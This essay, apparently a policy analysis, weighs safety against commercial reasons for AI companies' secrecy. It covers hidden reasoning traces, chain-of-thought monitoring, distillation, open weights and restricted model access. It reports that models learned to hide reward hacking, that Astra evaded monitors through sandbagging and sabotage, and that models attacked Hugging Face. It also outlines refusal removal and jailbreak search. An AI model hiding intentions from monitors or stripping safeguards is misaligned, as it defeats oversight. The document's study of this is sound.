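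Whether attackers already have the knowledge, or can easily get it, is also decisive. The company has to say which attackers it means, since a method known to state laboratories may still be worth hiding from criminals. It also has to consider what its product reveals. Competitors can sometimes copy a model's abilities by *distillation*, which means training another model on its outputs, so hiding the original training method is less useful. A company may reply that the separate facts are public but nobody has put them together. Under the executive order, a collection of unclassified facts can be classified on these grounds, but only if it reveals something that the separate facts don't. An AI company should likewise have to say what the combination adds.

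Safety doesn't justify keeping a secret from defenders, but it may still justify keeping it from the public. Even if Bayer was right to keep drawings of its tank out of the newspapers, that gave it no reason to keep the emergency services uninformed. Similarly, a company that cuts too much from a document has no safety reason to withhold the harmless material, but it can still withhold the dangerous part. Undisclosed cuts do wider damage, because readers who find one can no longer trust that the rest of the document is complete.

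Failing the remaining questions only lowers confidence in the safety reason. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous even if no outsider has reviewed them and the company promotes everything else. They may never be safe to publish, which is why the executive order makes an exception for weapon designs. For such material, a company can reasonably set a date to review the decision instead of a release date.

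Confidence should fall further if a company refuses independent review on commercial grounds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies can give governments sensitive commercial information at little risk if the governments keep it secure. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI promised to show more technical details to third parties who could advise on weighing competition and safety against scientific value. That was a good idea, but the report named no reviewer or date. Even a full review may be less independent than it looks if the reviewer hopes for more access later or, as METR admits doing, sets a high bar for objecting to redactions.

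A company that publishes good news about its filter but withholds bad news may have a safety reason, because attackers gain more from learning that a filter is broken than that it works. A fair comparison is therefore between similar details. If a company publishes the exact prompts its filter blocked last year but withholds the type of prompt that got through, it may be protecting an open gap. If it still withholds that information after closing the gap, embarrassment becomes a more likely explanation.

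The answers should not be added up into a score, because a reviewer and an end date can't make up for a secret that attackers already know. The published safety reason for withholding details of GPT-4 is unsupported, because the report described no way that disclosing them could lead to harm. Sutskever later gave a general explanation, that powerful models would make it easy to cause great harm. That could justify hiding a training method from people able to use it, but it is much harder to connect to the model's energy costs, which Vincent reports that OpenAI also withheld.

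### Keeping competitors from speeding up

A company may argue that publishing a training method would let competitors build powerful models sooner and make AI development as a whole more dangerous. This reason for secrecy is particularly hard to classify as safety or commercial because, if the argument is right, slowing competitors would both protect the public and increase the company's profits.

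The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about code and science could bring the leading developers closer together, so that any developer who paused for safety would lose the race. In an earlier mathematical model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams took more risks when they knew more about their own and one another's capabilities. The model assumes that the first team to succeed wins everything, so it probably overstates the danger in a market where several companies can prosper.

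The argument that secrecy gives a company time for safety work depends on how the company would use its lead, and on competitors not getting the method soon through their own research, distillation or hiring the company's staff. Suppose the company is 12 months ahead, publication would cut this to 6, and it would release its model as soon as a competitor caught up. Publication would then shorten a planned 9 months of safety testing by 3 months, but would not affect a planned 2 months of testing. Secrecy would still delay the competitor by 6 months, but that makes the world safer only if the competitor is less careful or its arrival would push others to hurry. Most companies probably think they are the careful one, so an outsider should not give that belief much weight.

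Secrecy could also speed up AI development. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) gives the usual commercial defence of trade secrets, that companies would invest less if competitors could copy their work for free. If that is true of AI, secrecy attracts money into building more powerful models. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes scholars who complained that secrecy slows innovation because companies duplicate one another's work. If the aim is to slow AI development for safety, that waste would be a benefit. It is unclear which effect is larger, and a company that relies on the safety argument should explain why it expects secrecy to slow development overall.

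Even if all of this holds, the argument covers only knowledge that makes models more capable. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures was plausibly good, and a competitor that adopts a better monitor usually makes the world safer. Techniques that improve both safety and capability need a separate judgement. The argument also doesn't justify withholding the method from a government that can keep it secret and isn't building a competing model.

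A company could make the argument more credible by accepting the constraints it implies. It could commit in advance to using a stated part of its lead for safety testing, let outsiders check that it did so, and stop advertising achievements that spur competitors. Without such commitments, slowing competitors is best treated as a commercial reason that may happen to protect people.

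## Hidden reasoning

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Users could not read this reasoning trace, also called a *chain of thought*, and saw a model-written summary instead. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons for hiding the trace: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the model through its reasoning.

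OpenAI hoped to read the model's reasoning traces for signs that, for example, it was manipulating a user. OpenAI thought this would work only if the model could write freely, so OpenAI could not train the traces to follow its content policy or to please readers. Untrained traces might contain things OpenAI didn't want people to see, so it hid them. It admitted that hiding them had disadvantages, and warned people who tried to extract them that they could lose access.

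Willison (2024), a programmer who builds software on language models, objected the same day in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. He called the decision "a big step backwards" because he wanted to know how a model had arrived at its answer. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want others to train their models on its reasoning.

User experience is the weakest of the three reasons. Raw traces are long and rambling, but a company can show a summary first and let interested users open the full trace. OpenAI also made an exception that suited it by showing o1's reasoning on several difficult problems in the same announcement. This was not necessarily inconsistent, because a few examples give competitors little to train on, but the public saw only traces that OpenAI had chosen.

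### What users can see

The Chinese developer DeepSeek, by contrast, showed users the whole trace of its R1 model in January 2025. According to Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, the visible trace became hugely popular and put pressure on Western developers to follow. Anthropic showed full traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month later. But with Claude 4 in May 2025, it began using a smaller model to condense long traces and told customers who wanted the raw text to contact its sales team.

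Google also replaced Gemini's detailed reasoning with a summary. A developer complained on Google's forum, in *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, that the summary was much worse and that Google had not documented the change. Programs could still receive the raw trace, but only in encrypted form.

| Developer | What users see |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summaries since o1; full traces only from its open-weight gpt-oss models |
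| Anthropic | Full traces in early 2025; summaries of long traces since Claude 4 |
| Google | Detailed traces until 2025; summaries since then |
| DeepSeek and other open-weight developers | Full traces, for anyone who runs the model on their own computers |

Companies can change these arrangements at any time, except for models that people have already downloaded. In February 2026, Anthropic complained that a competitor had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, so the company was evidently still hiding at least some of that reasoning then.

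### The monitoring argument

OpenAI's monitoring argument is that if users could read a model's reasoning, the company would come under pressure to clean it up, and that cleaned reasoning would give a monitor less information. The evidence for the second claim is much better than for the first.

Reasoning traces are useful to a monitor because training usually doesn't score them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) explains that reinforcement learning rewards a model for its final answer and affects the trace only indirectly. The trace may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

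Baker and colleagues, in *CoT Monitoring* (2025), tested this on programming tasks. They looked for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. GPT-4o caught a stronger model, o3-mini, far more effectively by reading its reasoning than by looking only at its actions and outputs. They then penalised a model in training whenever the monitor found a hack in its reasoning. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model continued to hack and stopped revealing its intention.

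Google later observed a similar effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google unintentionally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and wasn't used in any product. Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

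If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks mentioned in the trace fell only from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by how often it used hacking words would have thought its behaviour had greatly improved.

OpenAI found in 2026 that it had made a similar mistake with models it had already released. Some of its graders, which are models that score another model's work during training, could read the reasoning traces. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that this happened in 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had exposed traces to graders in 8% of attempts for three models, including Mythos.

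OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage. Its graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the model's score on a test of how well monitors could read that reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that saw a draft, mostly agreed but said these checks could miss a rare effect. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million attempts overall, and the graders marked down only those, it might learn to stop mentioning such wishes while its monitoring score stayed the same. Redwood Research thought it unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the training had suppressed anything so worrying.

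Whether 15 in a million is enough to change a model depends on how much training the model had. OpenAI left out the amount of training because it is commercially sensitive, and the reviewer called it the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's other main questions. Nobody suggested that the figure was dangerous to publish, but leaving it out made a safety claim harder to check.

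These results are good evidence against training models on how their reasoning looks, but much weaker evidence for hiding that reasoning from users. OpenAI's graders read the reasoning traces by mistake, and hiding the traces from users did nothing to prevent that. Hiding them also does not remove the indirect influences that Redwood Research lists, such as training on final answers, which can change how a model reasons, and training on text from earlier models whose reasoning was already hard to monitor.

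Some evidence supports the first step of the argument, that readers create pressure. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language because people found mixed languages hard to read, even though this made performance slightly worse. Customers may also prefer clean prose, but in Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of the evaluation group Apollo Research argues that messy, jargon-filled reasoning is a better sign because it suggests that training has done less to smooth it.

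But companies can resist this pressure. Anthropic left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's visible reasoning out of the training that shapes the model's personality. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with full reasoning traces and said it had not directly trained those traces, partly so that others could study monitoring. However, it advised developers not to show the raw traces to their users.

This argument for hiding reasoning traces is unusual because the predicted harm would come from the company's own response to readers' complaints. A company worried about giving in to those complaints could promise not to train on the traces and let an auditor check. OpenAI has already built a system that automatically detects when graders can see the traces.

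The safety argument is stronger for hiding particular passages. A model deciding whether to answer a question about a weapon may write out part of the answer, and its reasoning about a refusal may show an attacker what to argue next. A company can cut such passages from the copy it displays, mark the gaps, and keep the original for its monitors. This argument doesn't justify hiding harmless reasoning, such as the steps that led a model to make a spreadsheet error.

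### The copying argument

Reasoning traces are valuable to competitors. In early 2025, while Google still displayed Gemini's reasoning, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model on 1,000 examples of it. Their paper, *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, reports that training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and that the resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. The base model was already strong, so the traces probably drew out existing ability as much as they added new ability.

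A summary of a model's reasoning is likely to be less useful than the full trace for training another model. Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* that a model learned nearly as well from traces that reached wrong answers as from correct ones, but learned much less when they deleted or shuffled the steps. Summaries leave out steps, so a model should learn less from them, though neither experiment directly compared summaries with full traces.

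Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the best-known account of large-scale copying, accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, says it identified each company from technical evidence such as IP addresses and request metadata, in some cases with confirmation from others in the industry.

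| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding and computer vision; later, Claude's reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

These campaigns are evidence that hiding the traces was at best a partial obstacle. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct the real traces. Anthropic doesn't report how well either method worked, but if Li and colleagues are right that the order of the steps matters more than whether the answer is correct, even invented reasoning could be useful for training. And if 1,000 good traces can make a difference, a company with millions of exchanges could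 collect enough of them even if many attempts failed.

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and it wanted to copy Claude's coding and tool use. Much of what is worth copying in those areas is in the code and the actions, which Claude has to show its customers anyway.

Anthropic's safety argument is that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that the danger grows if the copier publishes the weights. This is a specific route to harm, and it is plausible for cyberattacks because the copiers wanted coding ability. But Anthropic gives no test results for the safeguards of any copied model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also strip out its safeguards, whether or not its developer copied anything. The safety benefit of hiding reasoning traces depends on how much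 sooner copying makes a dangerous ability available and how much of that speedup hiding the traces prevents, and Anthropic doesn't estimate either.

Anthropic may also be protecting its business. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* mentions trade secrets and competitive advantage alongside the danger of misuse, and all three companies sell competing models. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. These interests don't make the safety argument false, but they are a good reason to ask for more evidence than the company has published.

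Anthropic has other defences that don't hide anything from honest customers. It looks for patterns of copying, shares technical evidence with other developers, and has tightened identity checks for the kinds of account that copiers most often abuse. These defences are imperfect. The campaigns averaged only about 690 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might make, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Hiding traces therefore probably adds some protection, though it should slow a small team with little money more than it slows the large companies Anthropic accuses.

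The developer on Google's forum says that it is easy to trick at least one Gemini model into revealing its raw reasoning. If so, hiding the reasoning hurt Google's customers, who lost a useful feature, more than it hindered a determined competitor.

### What hiding costs users and researchers

When a program built on a model gives a wrong answer, its developer needs to know whether the model misread the question, lacked a fact or made a mistake partway through its reasoning. Each problem has a different fix. A reasoning trace often shows which it was, while a summary may leave out the step that went wrong.

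Customers also pay for reasoning they can't read. Willison noted that OpenAI charged for o1's hidden text as output and advised developers to allow about 25,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) for it. At o1-preview's launch price of $60 per million output tokens, using all of them would cost $1.50 per request. The customer can see how many tokens the model used but not whether it used them to work on the problem or to repeat itself.

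A summary can also mislead. Asimov Addendum complained in 2025 that outsiders had no tools to check whether summaries were faithful to the traces. Full traces can also be incomplete. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. A user who sees only a summary can't tell whether the model or the summariser left out something important.

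When reasoning is hidden, researchers lose evidence about dangerous behaviour. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*). The members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic about break-ins by its own models asked what the reasoning traces showed for much the same reason. Researchers can freely study the traces of open-weight models, but the most capable models are not open-weight.

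### Reasoning without words

Publishing every trace would not disclose reasoning that the model never wrote down. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, would reveal less of its thinking because of a new technique.

The technique is called *recurrent depth*, or a looped transformer. An ordinary language model passes its input through a series of layers once to produce a token, then repeats the process with that token added to the input. It can only do a limited amount of calculation in one pass, so it has to write out the intermediate results of a long calculation, where people can read them. A looped model passes the data through some of the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more calculation per token. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched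 ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

The report alarmed safety researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that, if true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that this is reassuring because GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in one pass, so a model with at most twice its depth must still write down much of its reasoning. In an article about looped models, Raschka treats it as an open question whether they hide reasoning at all.

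Pachocki's figure alone doesn't show how much a model can work out without writing anything down, because a better-trained model can do more with the same depth. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, found that models solve more problems this way as they become better at predicting text. Some changes of architecture have the same effect. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can give a model more control over what its trace contains. Measurements of both abilities are imperfect guides, but the researchers expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

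When OpenAI released Astra, it reported that the model's reasoning was substantially harder for monitors to read than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found that its models had little control over their written reasoning, and had called this good news. Astra had more control, and in some tests it avoided detection by deliberately doing badly or carrying out small acts of sabotage. OpenAI cautions that this evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitor. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. The UK's AI Security Institute also found Astra more opaque than earlier models, according to The Stack.

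It is unclear how much of this drop came from the looping. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's Tomek Korbak attributed it to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture. Several critics Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors may copy the technique and take it further. Besides lower costs, companies have another commercial reason to let their models reason silently, because reasoning that never appears in words is harder for others to copy through distillation.

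OpenAI had not announced the technique when an anonymous source described it. Pachocki then gave only one number and promised more details later. The design is a normal commercial secret, but its effect on monitoring is safety information, which OpenAI could have published without revealing the design. For example, it could have reported how hard a problem Astra can solve without writing anything. OpenAI did publish monitoring tests on release. It also promised not to let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit", but didn't define the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether a later model crosses it.

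### Who should see the reasoning

Competitors have no right to see a model's reasoning traces. A company may withhold them for commercial reasons without showing that this protects anyone, and withholding them may make the model harder to copy. But if the company calls this a safety measure, it should say which dangerous ability the traces would help others copy, and how long it thinks hiding them would delay a competitor that can ask the model to write out its reasoning again.

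Safety justifies removing dangerous passages from the traces ordinary users see, but very little else. The monitoring argument depends on a company not training on the traces, and it can show them to users without doing so. Summarizing every trace does badly on several of the procedure's questions, because the summaries don't mark what they omit and no company has said when it will stop using them. A company that still prefers summaries for commercial reasons should at least test them against the full traces and publish how often they mislead.

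Customers who build software on a model need more than that, and a company can check who they are. Anthropic's offer of raw traces through its sales staff was sensible in principle. The thousands of fraudulent accounts are a reason to check more strictly who gets this access, but honest customers could pass those checks.

Researchers are a harder case than they first appear, because a sample large enough to study, say a few thousand reasoning traces, is also large enough to train a competing model. A company can reasonably ask them to work on its own computers or to sign an agreement not to train on what they read, but it has no safety reason to refuse them altogether.

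The safety case for withholding traces is weakest for auditors and regulators, who can keep them confidential and have no model to train. They also need facts that the traces don't contain, such as how often graders saw the reasoning and how much training followed. The 2025 paper that Pachocki co-wrote asked developers to measure and report how well their models can be monitored. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) says the EU's code of practice turns that request into a filing to the European AI Office. For a looped model, the filing should also cover how much it can work out between one written word and the next.

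## Withheld weights and unreleased models

A company can start or stop showing its models' reasoning traces at any time, but it can't take back weights once it has released them. The safety case for secrecy is therefore stronger for weights than for anything else AI companies withhold, though how strong it is depends on what the model can do and how soon someone else will publish an equally capable one.

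*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer cannot undo the publication of a model. If the developer later learns that criminals are using the model, the criminals keep their copies. They can disable the safeguards, or train the model further to give it new dangerous abilities. The developer can issue a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. This problem is worse than with software patches, because the owner of a vulnerable web server is the likely victim and wants the patch, while the person who would have to install a corrected model is the attacker.

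A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but no government directive can recall copies that people have already downloaded. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic pulled earlier versions of its most powerful models because of government directives.

Developers train most open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is easy to undo. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity. When they removed it, the models largely stopped refusing but kept most of their other abilities. The safeguards on newer models seem no stronger. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found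 in 2026 that people can easily bypass the safeguards of open-weight models because nobody controls access to them. AISI calls the open-weight release of a dangerously capable model a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to begin with. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in 2025 with material about biological threats, and their models resisted a good deal of later training meant to restore the knowledge. This should work best for specialised knowledge. It seems unlikely to work for cyberattacks, because a model that writes code well will usually also be good at finding faults in it.

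Withholding a model's weights protects people only if nobody steals the weights. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes a RAND scale with five levels of security, the highest of which should stop the most capable attackers in the world. Google said in 2025 that its security for Gemini 2.5 matched level 2. Anthropic says its controls are not meant to stop nation-states. For now, then, withholding weights mainly keeps them from criminals and small groups, who could use a dangerous model but could not train one.

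### GPT-2

The argument for withholding weights first reached a wide public in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model could continue a passage of text plausibly for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news, so it at first published only the smallest version, then released larger ones in stages. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure.

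Although OpenAI had no patch to prepare, it and its partners used the delay to study possible misuse and build a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output.

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own version of the full GPT-2 model, trained with about $50,000 worth of donated computing. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, so withholding the weights was futile. Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month, while OpenAI had already waited several months. OpenAI published the full weights that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

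OpenAI concluded that staged release was a useful precedent, while critics argued that the danger had been imaginary or that secrecy had been useless. Some moved from one argument to the other. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a similar model, he wrote that such models were dangerous and that researchers needed open access to build defences.

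The evidence was too thin to support either side. People may have rarely misused GPT-2 because it wrote too poorly to be worth the trouble, or they may have misused it without anyone noticing. The replication showed that two skilled students with donated computers could match OpenAI in six months, but not that a spammer would have made the effort.

The danger is much easier to demonstrate now. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the carefully maintained OpenBSD. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in later tests a Mythos model wrote an exploit for a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes. Students can no longer replicate the leading models, which cost close to $1 billion each to train, according to Delaney and Acharya. But large companies can, and some publish the weights, so withholding a model's weights still gives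 a head start of a few months, about what OpenAI had in 2019.

### The case for publishing weights

Arditi and colleagues could study refusal only because they could look inside the models, which a customer of a hosted model can't do. Outside researchers have also used open weights to find faults in closed models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to search automatically for strings of text that overcame refusals, and found that many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial systems. The finding helped the companies learn about a weakness they shared, but it also showed that attackers can practise on an open model before attacking a closed one.

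Critics of closed models also worry that if a few companies hold all the most capable models, they will decide who may use them, for what and at what price, and outsiders will have little means of checking them. Seger and colleagues take this seriously but think that developers could provide many of the benefits of releasing weights with less risk, by giving researchers and auditors deeper access and giving the public some say in release decisions. They admit that these substitutes have shortcomings. One is that a company can refuse access to a researcher whose findings would embarrass it, whereas researchers don't need permission to study a model they have downloaded.

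Defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts this with the view of SaferAI's Papadatos that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Delangue and Papadatos are probably both right about the defenders they have in mind, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

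The hardest objection to withholding weights is that others will soon publish an equally capable model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects a research group's estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the gap for cyberattack skills, and AISI did the same. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached.

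| Estimate | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | August 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The gap seems to be wider for cyberattacks than for general ability. All these estimates start from models that the public or approved customers could use. Companies have stronger unreleased models, so the time between a company first having an ability and anyone being able to download a model with that ability is longer than the table shows.

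### What a delay buys

When the gap is a few months, withholding has only a temporary effect, but it can still be useful. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and Delaney and Acharya call it an "adaptation buffer". Whether the gap protects anyone depends on how defenders use that time.

Suppose a company has a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and a rival will publish the weights of an equal model *L* months later. Defenders need *D* months to find and repair their flaws with the model's help, and they start *s* months after the company first has it. If they start before the rival publishes, their systems are exposed for

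*s + D − L* months, or not at all if this is negative.

If the company had published its weights on the first day, defenders would have started that day and been exposed for *D* months. Withholding the weights therefore saves them *L − s* months of exposure, up to a maximum of *D*. The next table gives the months of exposure that remain if defenders start immediately.

| Rival publishes after | Defenders need 2 months | Defenders need 6 months | Defenders need 12 months |
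|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 months | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a company has a six-month lead over its rival and defenders need six months with the model to prepare, withholding the weights fully protects them only if they have access from the start. If they get access after four months, they are exposed for four months after the rival publishes, instead of six. If they start only when the rival publishes, they are still exposed for the full six months, but half a year later. That delay has some value, since better tools may appear in the meantime, but much less than the company's claim implies. Giving defenders access a month earlier helps them as much as keeping the weights secret from rivals for an extra month, and the company has far more control over when defenders get access.

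Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, offers some idea of how long defenders need. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Volunteers who maintain free software were much slower. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. The company had confirmed another 827 but not yet passed them on. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Counting flaws of every severity, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

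If those 75 patches took two months, maintainers were producing fewer than 40 a month. Patching all 1,357 serious flaws within six months would take about 226 a month, six times as many. Anthropic expected the pace to rise, because the usual 90-day window had barely begun and some projects patch flaws without announcing it. But it acknowledged that the low number also reflected a shortage of people. Finding more flaws during the head start does little for safety if maintainers don't have time to fix them.

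A security fix protects users only after they install it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. For six releases, the model turned fixes into working exploits at roughly $1,000 each. An open-weight model that has a fix to work from can therefore be dangerous without being as capable as Mythos.

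A six-month lead is probably enough for a well-staffed company that updates its product automatically. It is too short for many volunteer projects, and it only postpones the danger for systems whose owners never install patches. In October 2026, after PHP2Shell and several other serious flaws, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He also took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that defenders were at least responding.

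### Fable and Mythos

A company can sell a dangerous model with restrictions or limit it to approved users. In April 2026 Anthropic said that no existing safeguards were good enough to release Mythos publicly. In June it began to sell the same underlying model in two forms. The public one, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that passed requests on certain subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Approved defenders could use Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards.

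Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that they sometimes caught harmless requests. A biologist with an ordinary question might therefore pay for a stronger answer and get a weaker one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says that the newer versions also share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to all users, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

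This handles the problem better than refusing to release the model at all. Defenders get the model early, the public gets most of its usefulness, and Anthropic said in advance that it would end the restriction once safeguards were good enough. However, Anthropic itself decided when they were good enough, and it had a financial incentive to release the model.

Anthropic's arrangement for Fable and Mythos depends on keeping the weights secret. The two are the same model, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would have a model as dangerous as Mythos. The arrangement also depends on the safeguards, because a customer who gets round them has some of the abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved organisations.

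Vetting organisations also leaves the risk that one of their employees will leak access. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10%. With 1,000 it is 63%, and with 3,000 it is 95%. The 0.1% is invented, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they show why it is hard to widen access, as defenders need, and still keep everyone else out. A company can at least cut off leaked access once it notices, which it can't do with leaked weights.

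### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and said that it had found no sign of a breach in its own systems.

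*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that one member of the group worked for a contractor and had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's systems. The group then guessed where the model was, using what it knew of Anthropic's past practices from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training work. The popular version of the story mentions only the guess. The guess alone was not enough to reach the model, but the contractor's access should not have been enough either. This may be the same incident as one that Anthropic says it closed in April, in which contractors obtained an API key.

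If the account is right, the protection was partly security by obscurity in the strict sense, because it relied on outsiders not knowing how Anthropic named or placed its models. Someone who had learned those habits from older models could have used them to help find the new one. A separate permission for Mythos would have stopped even a person who knew exactly where it was.

The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, and no one reported that it had taken the weights. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have gained access. That is possible, but there is evidence only that a contractor's friends did.

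### Models that never leave the company

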